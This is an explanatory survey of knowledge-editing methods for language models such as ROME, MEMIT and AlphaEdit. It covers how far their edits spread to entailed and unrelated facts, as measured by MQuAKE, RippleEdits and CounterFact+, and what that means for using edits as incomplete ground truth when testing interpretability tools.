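# Ripple effects of knowledge edits as an incomplete ground truth for testing interpretability tools

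## What is a knowledge edit, and why test an interpretability tool with one?

A knowledge edit is a deliberate change that makes a language model give a new answer about one fact, such as who leads a country. Researchers developed knowledge edits to keep models up to date without the expense of retraining them. Edits can also be used to test interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what happens inside a model. The tester edits one fact, runs the tool on the model before and after the edit, and checks whether the two reports differ as they should. This works only if the tester knows what the edit did to the model, and usually the tester knows only part of it. An edit updates some of the facts that depend on the edited one, leaves others unchanged, and alters the model's answers about a few unrelated facts.

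### Facts, edits and their consequences

Researchers who edit models represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for edited models, includes the triple (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). To check whether a model holds this fact, a tester turns the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and sees whether the model completes it with the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, which Zhong and colleagues write as (s, r, o → o*). In this example, Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson, a change they took from copies of the public database Wikidata dated April 2021 and April 2023.

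Facts also link into chains. The triple (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson) begins where the first one ends, and together they answer the question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" A question that requires chaining two or more facts is called a multi-hop question. If the edit makes Sunak prime minister, the right answer becomes Akshata Murty, even though the edit was not about anyone's spouse. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) named such consequences the ripple effect of an edit, which it defines as the set of facts that a model must add, alter or drop to match the world as it would be after the edit. Some later papers use the phrase more loosely, for any side effect.

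### Ways to edit a model

Some editing methods make a small, calculated change to chosen weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. They ran a model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that it no longer answered correctly. They then put back single internal states from the clean run to see which ones restored "Seattle". States in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, had a strong effect. Their editing method, ROME, treats a block in one of those layers as a lookup table, where a pattern for the subject (the key) retrieves a pattern for what the model has stored about it (the value). ROME computes the key, searches for a value that makes the model produce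 the new object, and adjusts one weight matrix so that the key retrieves the new value.

Two later methods build on this. MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, introduced by Fang, Jiang and colleagues in a 2024 paper of the same name, first removes any part of the change that would disturb a set of facts to be preserved. Fang and colleagues prove that the model's output on those facts stays the same. Since nobody has a full list of what a model has stored, the preserved set is in practice a random sample of about 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and the proof covers only that sample. These methods all assume that a fact can be located in the weights, an assumption that *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*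 (2026) describes as still controversial.

MEND, the method from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains a separate network to do the editing. As *PropMEND* (2025) describes it, MEND computes the gradient for the new fact (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights), passes that gradient through the editor network, and applies the result to the model.

Finetuning trains the model further on the new answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) repeats the common complaint that plain finetuning damages too much unrelated knowledge to serve as an editing method. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) disputes this complaint. It attributes the poor results to a flawed implementation and finds that finetuning edits well once the flaw is fixed.

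The easiest method is to state the new fact in the prompt, before the question, without changing the weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) counts this as an edit if the model's answer switches from the old object to the new one. The drawback for testing a tool is that the prompt now contains the words "Rishi Sunak", so the tool could report them without having read anything deeper in the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses such edits to test measures of whether explanations of a model's answers are faithful, but it holds the inserted sentence fixed and leaves it out of the scoring.

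The criteria for a good edit have widened over time. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues set four criteria for an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The model should prefer "baseball" on the original prompt, give the same answer to rephrased questions, keep its answer about Kobe Bryant's sport, and still write fluent text. None of these requires a model edited to name a new prime minister to also update its answer about the prime minister's spouse. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, because it requires new answers to every question that logically depends on the edited fact.

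### Why a tool's output is hard to check

An interpretability tool turns a model's weights or activations (the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a text) into something a person can read. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether some concept is present. Other tools label the parts of a network, trace which parts affect an answer, or have a language model describe activations in words.

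*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, argues that every such description is a hypothesis until someone validates it, and that the field has often skipped this step. A faithful description is hard to tell from one that only sounds plausible. The review cites work in which human annotators gave the same direction in a model's activations very different meanings, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. It also cites evidence that the output of some attribution methods, which are supposed to show what a model relied on, does not depend on the model.

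More recent tools have the same problem. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent had to predict whether a given feature caused a given behavior of a model. The agent did no better with any of three tools that read activations than it did with the transcript alone. The tools supplied useful information in some cases, but in others they missed important information or misled the agent.

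A natural way to test an interpretability tool is to compare its reading of a model with the correct one. Nobody has the correct reading for a large trained model; correct readings exist mainly for small networks that researchers build by hand or compile from a known program.

### Testing without an oracle

Software engineers have long had the same difficulty. They use the term "test oracle" for a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behavior from incorrect behavior, and many programs lack one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define "ground truth" as an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict, and add that nobody can know it in all but the most trivial cases. Real oracles are approximations. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

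*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test a program without an oracle. Suppose a program looks for the shortest route between two points in a large network and returns one of length 34. Checking that no shorter route exists may be impractical. But the tester can swap the start and the end and run the program again. If the second length is not 34, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the correct length.

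A rule like this, which states how the outputs on related inputs must compare, is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) breaks testing with such a rule into four steps: choose an input, transform it, run the program on both versions, and check the relation. Its example is a program that labels the sentiment of a sentence. The program should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label, whatever that label is.

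Passing such a test proves little by itself because, as *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) points out, a program can satisfy the relation and still contain faults. A failure is stronger evidence if the relation had to hold. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that swapping start and end is uninformative if the network contains one-way links, because the two distances may then differ even when the program is correct.

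Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) ran into this limit in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, where they applied the method to SHAP and LIME, two tools that score how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. One of their relations is that changing a feature with a near-zero score should hardly matter, but on average between 26% and 33% of such features did matter. They treat a violation as a reason to look further, not as proof that the tools were wrong, because every feature might carry some weight, or a low-ranked feature might act through its interaction with others.

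### The before-and-after test

Interpretability research has used a crude relation of this sort for some time. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a check in which researchers scramble the labels in the training data, train a second model on them, and confirm that the tool explains the two models differently. The check catches a tool that ignores the model. It gives no indication of what the difference should be. A knowledge edit promises a sharper test, because the tester chose the change and can say in advance what the tool ought to find:

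1. Pick a fact that the original model answers correctly.
2. Write the answer key, the list of reports that should change and reports that should stay the same, before running the tool.
3. Make the edit, and confirm with the original question and several rephrasings that the model now gives the new answer.
4. Run the tool on the original and the edited model, with the same inputs and settings.
5. Compare the two reports and mark the differences against the key. An expected difference that is missing counts as a miss, and one that the key does not contain counts as a false alarm.

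In software testing terms, the tool is the program, the two models are its related inputs, and the answer key is the metamorphic relation. Running the tool twice on the original model also helps, because any difference between those two reports is noise.

This procedure is appealing because it doesn't require trust in whoever built the tool. Builders tend to present the examples that came out well. In a before-and-after test, an outsider can choose the fact, make the edit, and not tell the builder what it was until the reports are in. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and Balaji, 2026) describes a similar check that the researchers ran on their own system, which compares the texts that two models write and describes how they differ. The researchers planted known changes in behavior and confirmed that the system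 recovered them before running it on real interventions, including knowledge edits.

### Requested, entailed and actual change

The weak point is the second step. "The change that the edit made" can mean three different things. The requested change is the single new answer that the edit was meant to produce. An entailed change is a change in another fact that should follow if the edited fact were true. The actual change is any difference between the original and the edited model, wanted or not. All actual change beyond the requested answer is spillover, and spillover that nothing in the edited fact entails is collateral change. For a model trained on text from 2021, the example looks like this:

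| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer if the edited fact were true | What a new answer would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the British Prime Minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak | Requested change |
| Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty | Entailed change |
| Who is married to Boris Johnson? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson | Collateral change |
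| Who is the Prime Minister of Canada? | Justin Trudeau | Justin Trudeau | Collateral change |

The tester knows exactly what change was requested, because the tester wrote it, but which other changes it entails is open to argument. The spouse is an easy case. It is less clear whether making Sunak prime minister means that somebody else must be Chancellor of the Exchequer, the post he held in 2021. Cohen and colleagues write only that a footballer's move to a new team "might" change the country he lives in, and they limit their tests to facts within two steps of the edited one, because the full set of consequences can be very large.

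The tool examines the actual change to the model, and testers have measured only a small part of that change. When Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME on a standard set of 10,000 records, each record held one fact to edit, one rephrasing and one unrelated fact. A single unrelated question tests very little of what else the model can answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) questions whether the usual measures capture the harm that edits do to other knowledge. Even a very long list of questions would test only the model's answers, while many tools read activations, which an edit can change without changing any answer.

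Suppose a tool reports that the edited model still links the British Prime Minister's spouse to Carrie Johnson. A key that lists the entailed changes would count this as a miss. But the edited model may well still answer "Carrie Johnson", since Zhong and colleagues found that edited models get most multi-hop questions wrong. If it does, the key has marked a correct report as wrong. The same key would count a true report of damage to the Canadian answer as a false alarm. It would also give a perfect score to a tool that deduced what should follow from Sunak becoming prime minister without examining the model's internals.

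## How much of what follows from an edited fact changes with it?

With the editing methods of 2022 and 2023, usually less than half of what follows from an edited fact changed with it, and the share varied widely with the type of consequence. The original evidence came from two 2023 benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits. Both take facts from Wikidata, work out which other answers should change after an edit, and test edited models on those questions. Methods from 2025 and 2026 do much better on some of these questions but hardly better on others.

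### MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from chains of two, three or four linked facts. They picked 37 common relations by hand and used only entities that many Wikipedia articles link to. They also discarded any chain containing a fact that GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, could not recall individually. So if GPT-J gets a whole chain wrong before any edit, it can recall each fact but has failed to combine them.

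For each remaining chain, they replaced one or more objects with random alternatives of the right type and worked out the new answer. One chain runs from the film *WALL-E* to its creator Andrew Stanton, to his employer Pixar, to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, so the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator should now be headquartered in Beijing. Because the edits are deliberately false, the model can't have learned the new answer in training.

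The full set has 9,218 of these counterfactual questions: 4,879 with two hops, 2,535 with three and 1,804 with four. ChatGPT wrote three phrasings of each, and Zhong and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got any one of the three right. They ran their experiments on a subset of 3,000, editing the facts for one question at a time. On GPT-J they found the following (all figures are percentages):

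| Method | Edits that the model recalls | Chains with every single fact recalled | Multi-hop questions, answered directly | Multi-hop questions, answered in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Finetuning (one layer) | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEMIT succeeded on 96.2% of the edits, and in 91.3% of cases the edited model could recall every fact in the new chain, but it answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. This score should be compared with the unedited model's 40.5% on the same chains with their original facts, because GPT-J often failed to combine facts even before any edits. A tester therefore has to check that the original model could follow the same chain before counting a missing entailed change as a failure of the edit.

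Some of the missing consequences appear when the model writes out the intermediate facts before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), which raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%. Whether an entailed fact "changed" therefore depends partly on how the tester asks. The same edited model may name the old prime minister's spouse when asked directly and the new prime minister's spouse when it works through the steps.

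A smaller set of 1,868 questions covers real changes between 2021 and 2023, including the change of British prime minister. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on every edit, but GPT-J then answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 34.3% before editing. MEND did better, with GPT-J getting 16.0% right when it answered directly and 38.2% when it answered in steps. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND happens to be good at editing a few relations, such as "head of state".

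Making many edits at once lowers the scores further. When Zhong and colleagues inserted the edits for all 3,000 questions together, MEMIT's score with step-by-step answers fell from 11.8% to 5.4%.

They also proposed an alternative, MeLLo, which leaves the weights alone and keeps the edits in an external list. The model splits a question into steps, drafts an answer to each, and checks the draft against the most relevant entry in the list. When the list held one question's edits, GPT-J scored 38.9%, close to its 39.5% before editing. GPT-J could thus work out the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt, but mostly not when it had been edited into the weights.

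### RippleEdits

MQuAKE covers only consequences that a chain of facts leads to. Cohen and colleagues wanted a broader picture, and for RippleEdits they defined six criteria. They illustrate them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a logical rule change too | Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling |
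| Compositionality I | The model can continue from the new object to another fact | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The model can reach the new object from a different subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | The edit also holds under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson now has Carminowe as a sibling |
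| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject remain | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Preservation and relation specificity test whether an edit changes facts it should leave alone, and the other four criteria test whether it changes the facts that follow from it. All the questions stay within two hops of the edit, though some edits should change far more facts than others. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language that people in Rome speak. They call the number of facts that an edit affects its severity, and they expect edits to popular entities to be more severe.

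Cohen and colleagues wrote templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations to generate the questions. The paper's abstract and that of the 2024 journal version both report 5,000 edits, but the statistics list 4,000. These are 2,000 recent facts added to Wikidata or revised there after July 2022, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen entities, and 1,000 false facts about entities with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.

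An edit counts towards the scores only if the model gives the new answer when asked directly, and a question counts only if the model already had the facts needed to answer it. For example, before asking about a person's new siblings, the tester confirms that the model can name the new mother's children. The second condition is sensible because a model cannot draw a consequence from facts it lacks, but together the two conditions exclude many edits and questions. For GPT-J, on average across methods, 801 of the 2,000 recent edits and 717 of the 1,000 random ones remained, along with about a third of the questions.

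The rule also makes methods hard to compare, because different edits pass under each one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of the same 100 edits passed, depending on the model and method. It warns against comparing the resulting scores without allowing for this difference.

Averaged over the six criteria, the weight-editing methods scored between 38% and 66%. The averages conceal very large differences:

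- Aliases nearly always followed the edit. Accuracy was at least 86.8% for every model, method and subset.
- Logical consequences followed far more often for obscure entities than for popular ones. With ROME on GPT-J, the model got 53.8% of them right for random entities and 5.5% for popular entities.
- Different methods failed on different criteria. On GPT-2, MEND got 39.1% of logical consequences right, against 26.5% for ROME. On the two compositionality criteria, MEND managed only 17.0% and 13.6%, and ROME about 38% on both.

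The gap between popular and obscure entities is inconvenient for testing interpretability tools, because testers will naturally pick a well-known fact that the model is sure to recall. Because editing methods differ, an answer key written for a ROME edit may also be wrong for a MEND edit of the same fact.

The edits also damaged many facts that should have stayed fixed. On GPT-2, the three weight-editing methods scored between 34.4% and 39.1% on relation specificity, which tests other facts about the edited person. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, so it got more than 60% of them wrong afterward.

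Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any change to the weights. It beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. ROME edits also worked better on larger models, although LLaMA with the fact in its prompt came close to the much larger GPT-3.

Cohen and colleagues then sorted the models' failures into three groups, using 200 failures for each combination of three models and two methods (ROME and prompting). In the "no effect" group, the model gave its original answer. In the "abstaining" group, it avoided the question with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery". In the "noise" group, it gave a different wrong answer or wrote unrelated text.

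| Model | Method | No effect | Abstaining | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | Prompting | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | Prompting | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | Prompting | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In at least 68% of the failures, then, the answer became wrong or evasive instead of staying as it was. This probably overstates how often that happens for entailed changes, because the sample came from the whole benchmark, and a failure on a fact that should have stayed fixed is a change by definition. Even so, when an expected consequence fails to appear, the old fact may not remain in place either. After an edit to the prime minister, the model may link the prime minister's spouse to Akshata Murty, Carrie Johnson, somebody else, or nobody. An answer key that allows only for Murty or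 Johnson will often be wrong, whichever of them it lists.

### Facts that should have stayed the same

RippleEdits tests other facts about the edited subject. The older CounterFact dataset, which Meng and colleagues made to evaluate ROME, covers other subjects that share the original object. For example, if an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, Montesquieu's should still be French. The CounterFact score is the share of these other subjects for which the model still rates the original object as more likely than the new one. GPT-J's score fell only slightly after editing, from 0.83 to 0.79 with ROME and to 0.82 with MEMIT.

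Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, showed that this result no longer holds after a small change to the prompt. They put a sentence stating the edit in front of each test prompt. For example, the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then must complete a sentence about Montesquieu's. They called this version of the test CounterFact+.

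| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Finetuning (constrained, one layer) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The extra sentence misleads even the unedited model, causing a drop of about 0.20. The drop is more than twice as large after editing with ROME or MEMIT, and the excess is damage that the original test missed. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, for example, used ROME to edit a version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the preceding text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such associations "loud facts".

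They also pointed out that the CounterFact score compares only two words, the original object and the new one. The Louvre edit made "Vatican" more likely too, which that comparison cannot register. So they added a measure that takes in the model's whole vocabulary, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities of the two models:

NKL = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

Here P(w) is the probability that the original model gives to word w after a neighbor's prompt, P\*(w) is the edited model's probability for the same word, and the sum is over all words. The divergence is zero if the edit didn't change the predictions. On GPT-J, adding the edit sentence to the prompts raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT.

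The divergence is attractive for before-and-after tests because it measures actual change without requiring anyone to decide the right answer. The CounterFact+ result is also a reason to choose inputs carefully. A tester who runs an interpretability tool on texts about the Louvre will naturally use prompts that mention the Louvre, and ROME does the most collateral damage on those prompts.

### Multi-hop questions on newer models

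These results all come from old models and editing methods from 2021 and 2022. Newer methods have raised the multi-hop scores considerably, even on the same model. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested several of them on GPT-J with a revised version of the 3,000 MQuAKE questions. CaKE, a method from 2025, has another language model write practice questions that use the new fact, then finetunes on them. After editing with CaKE, GPT-J answered 56.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues' own method, MCircKE, traces which components of the model carry information when it answers a chained question, and finetunes only those. It raised the score to 59.3%.

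These figures are not directly comparable with the 7% from 2023. ROME scored 23.2% in the same comparison, more than three times its original 7.4% on the same model, probably because the questions and scoring differed. The fair comparison, 23.2% against 59.3%, still shows a large gain. MCircKE also has an advantage that a general-purpose editor would lack, because it chooses which components to change by running the model on a chain of the facts in question.

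Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that such averages mix two kinds of question. In some, the edited fact is the last step of the chain, so the answer is the new object. In others, the new object is only an intermediate step. For example, if an edit makes the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, a question about the official language of her country has the answer "Latvian", a word that does not appear in the edit. Most of the benchmark's two-hop questions are of the first kind, including 241 of the 300 cases that Shi ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

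Plain finetuning gets 81% to 89% of those right across three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B). On 213 questions where the new object is only an intermediate step, not the answer, it gets 30% right. CaKE does no better on these, at 27% to 34%, so its higher average comes from the easier questions. In the Lipnitskaya example, the correct answer is "Latvian", but the finetuned model answers "Latvia" and CaKE's model answers "Russian". Between 25% and 56% of the two methods' errors on these questions repeat the new object, as the answer "Latvia" does.

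Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to finetuning that makes a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lipnitskaya" produce nearly the same internal state as the word "Latvia". With LEGIBLE, the three models answer 71%, 62% and 63% of the 213 questions correctly. The unedited models score 54%, 51% and 52% on the same chains with their original facts. On a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE scores 78%, compared with 61% for the unedited model and 38% for plain finetuning. The scoring is generous because it accepts any output that contains the right answer. When Shi also rejected outputs that named the old answer or the intermediate object, LEGIBLE's scores fell to between 45% and 53%, but they stayed above those of the unedited models under the same rule.

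A model can now get more of the two-hop consequences right for an edited fact than for a fact it learned in ordinary training. In 2023, the best weight edits recovered a fifth of what the unedited model could do when it answered directly. The improvement is the clearest since the first benchmarks, but it comes from one method on a few mid-sized models.

ROME and its relatives have the opposite weakness to finetuning. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME on GPT-J and scored the two positions separately, and Shi did the same for AlphaEdit. Side by side, the results look like this:

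| Method | Model | New object is a step on the way | New object is the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (He and colleagues) | GPT-J | 28% | 4% |
| AlphaEdit (Shi) | Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 9% |
| Finetuning (Shi) | Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 81% to 89% (three models) |
| LEGIBLE (Shi) | Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 82% |

When the edited fact is the last step in answering a question, the question doesn't name the fact's subject. For example, "Where is the tallest building in the world?" doesn't mention the Burj Khalifa, but ROME and AlphaEdit attach the new fact to the subject's name. The same entailed change can therefore be likely under one editing method and very unlikely under another. On questions that name the edited subject and continue from the new object, AlphaEdit does about as well as the unedited Qwen2.5-7B does with its own facts (53% against 54%).

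Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *EtCon*. They applied edits one after another without resetting the model, let it answer freely, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Their method first finetunes a few layers on the new answer together with reasoning that the model wrote itself, then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that arrive at the new fact. Models edited this way correctly answered 24.2% of two-hop, 14.6% of three-hop and 33.3% of four-hop questions, compared with 13.9%, 11.3% and 9.5% for AlphaEdit. The unedited model had scored 69.1%, 36.2% and 85.4% with the original facts.

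Part of this shortfall comes from failed edits rather than limited spreading, since only 54.1% of EtCon's edits and 20.4% of AlphaEdit's stuck. A before-and-after test that makes one edit to a fresh copy of the model avoids most of this difficulty, so the results matter more for tests that reuse one model for many edits.

### RippleEdits on newer methods

Recent scores on RippleEdits are about as uneven as the original ones. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another method in the same family as MEMIT, reports results for 100 edits to popular entities:

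| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT carry every edit over to the subject's aliases but get at most a quarter of the logical consequences right. The zeros for compositionality II fit the pattern in multi-hop questions, because this criterion asks for the new object through another subject. MEMIT surprisingly scores 13% on aliases, whereas Cohen and colleagues found at least 86.8% in every setting, so even the most dependable result of 2023 does not hold everywhere.

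LEGIBLE scores 63%, 49% and 56% on compositionality I across Shi's three models, compared with about 30% for CaKE. Ordinary finetuning answers 76% to 80% of the compositionality II questions correctly, though there were only 25 to 40 of these questions per model.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on logical consequences, with 72.1% on Llama-3-8B for its method, JNO, and 60.5% for AlphaEdit. However, every method in that comparison received the related facts along with the main edit and wrote them into the model too, so the scores don't measure how far an edit spreads by itself. They do suggest that the problem is hard, since more than a quarter of the logical consequences still failed to appear with JNO.

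### The cost to other facts

Editing methods that change more of what follows from a fact often also change more of what should stay the same. When He et al. used ROME to write the same fact into six layers of GPT-J instead of one, the multi-hop score, averaged over both positions of the edited fact, rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the CounterFact score for neighbors fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the edited model's text became highly repetitive.

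LEGIBLE avoids the worst of this trade-off because its training includes a term that keeps the model's answers about a few other subjects of the same relation from changing. On Qwen2.5-7B, the edited model answered correctly for 66% of neighboring subjects and 92% of unrelated facts, compared with 39% and 82% after CaKE. AlphaEdit did better than both, with 98% and 99%.

AlphaEdit looks much less precise when the questions concern facts closer to the edit. On GPT-J, Huang and colleagues measured the share of nearby facts that the model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards, such as the nationality of a footballer whose team the edit had changed. The average across five methods was 64.7%, and AlphaEdit was the worst at 71.2%. *SUIT* reports a smaller loss, about 40% of the unrelated facts about the edited subject after an AlphaEdit edit.

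These studies used different models and procedures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Shi counted facts about other subjects as neighbors, while Huang and colleagues included other facts about the edited subject. A tester who edits Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and then checks only Montesquieu's could conclude that AlphaEdit had changed nothing else, and miss that the model now gives the wrong birthplace for Darrieux.

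## Why do some related facts change and others not, and can this be predicted?

Whether an edit changes a related fact depends on how the model retrieves that fact, and only loosely on whether the fact follows from the edit. For ROME, the update formula shows this directly. Several measures computed before the edit correlate with how much other facts change. These measures can rank facts by risk, but they don't reliably predict what will happen to a particular fact.

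### How a ROME edit spreads

ROME's lookup table is a weight matrix W in a middle layer. Multiplying W by a key k gives a value Wk, which the layer adds to the model's internal state. Meng and colleagues replace W with an edited matrix Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- k\* is the key for the edited subject. ROME computes it by running the model on texts that end with the subject's name, each with different random words before the name, and averaging the activations at the name's last piece.
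- v\* is the value that the key should retrieve after the edit. The search for this value penalizes changes in how the model continues a sentence such as "The Space Needle is a".
- C records which directions are common among keys in general, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that aᵀb is a single number, the dot product of a and b.

To find out what the edit does to some other fact, multiply Ŵ by that fact's key k and subtract the old value Wk:

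Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The term in the first brackets is the shift that the edit makes for its own subject. The fraction after it is a single number, which we can call the spillover ratio. The ratio is 1 for the edited key. If it is 0.3 for another key, the layer's output for that key moves by 30% of the same shift. If it is 0, the output doesn't move, and if it is negative, the output moves in the opposite direction.

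The ratio does not depend on what logically follows from the edit. Suppose an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, and the key for "Canada" has a ratio of 0.3 with the key for "United Kingdom". Every lookup with the Canadian key then receives 30% of the shift towards "Rishi Sunak", although the edit implies nothing about Canada. If the key for "Rishi Sunak" has a ratio of 0, this layer does not shift the answer to "What office does Rishi Sunak hold?", although that answer should change. Even a high ratio only passes on the shift towards the new object, which contains nothing that would change the answer about the prime minister's spouse from "Carrie Johnson" to "Akshata Murty".

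An example with two-number keys shows what C does. Suppose the first number tends to be large in all keys, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let k\* = (2, 1) and k = (2, −0.4). Without C, the ratio would be (4 − 0.4) / (4 + 1) = 0.72, mostly because both keys have the large first number that nearly every key has. C⁻¹ divides that number's contribution by 4, and the ratio drops to (1 − 0.4) / (1 + 1) = 0.3. ROME therefore gives less weight to overlap that is common among keys, which limits the average damage but doesn't guarantee that the damage will be small for any particular key.

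The formula also helps explain why edits damage other facts about the same subject so much. These models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of a name cannot depend on the words that follow. "Danielle Darrieux was born in" and "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" produce the same key at the name, so both lookups receive nearly the full shift. Only the later layers can keep the birthplace intact, by selecting the information relevant to the rest of the sentence.

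The derivation is exact, but it covers only one layer and one editing method. The later layers are nonlinear, so whether a 30% shift changes the model's answer may depend on how much more probable that answer was than the alternatives. MEMIT changes several layers, AlphaEdit forces the shift to zero for the keys in its preserved set, and finetuning has no comparable formula.

### Facts that the model looks up elsewhere

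A fact can also stay unchanged because the model retrieves it from a part of the network that the edit didn't modify. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain. The edited model answers Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

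To find the reason, Zhang and colleagues examined GPT-J with the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In two-hop questions, the entity the question doesn't name (Spain, in the example) showed most strongly in layers 15 to 17, at the end of the question. The answer followed in layers 21 to 24. They then suppressed the unnamed entity in one layer at a time. Doing so around layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the right answer, while suppressing an unrelated word had no clear effect.

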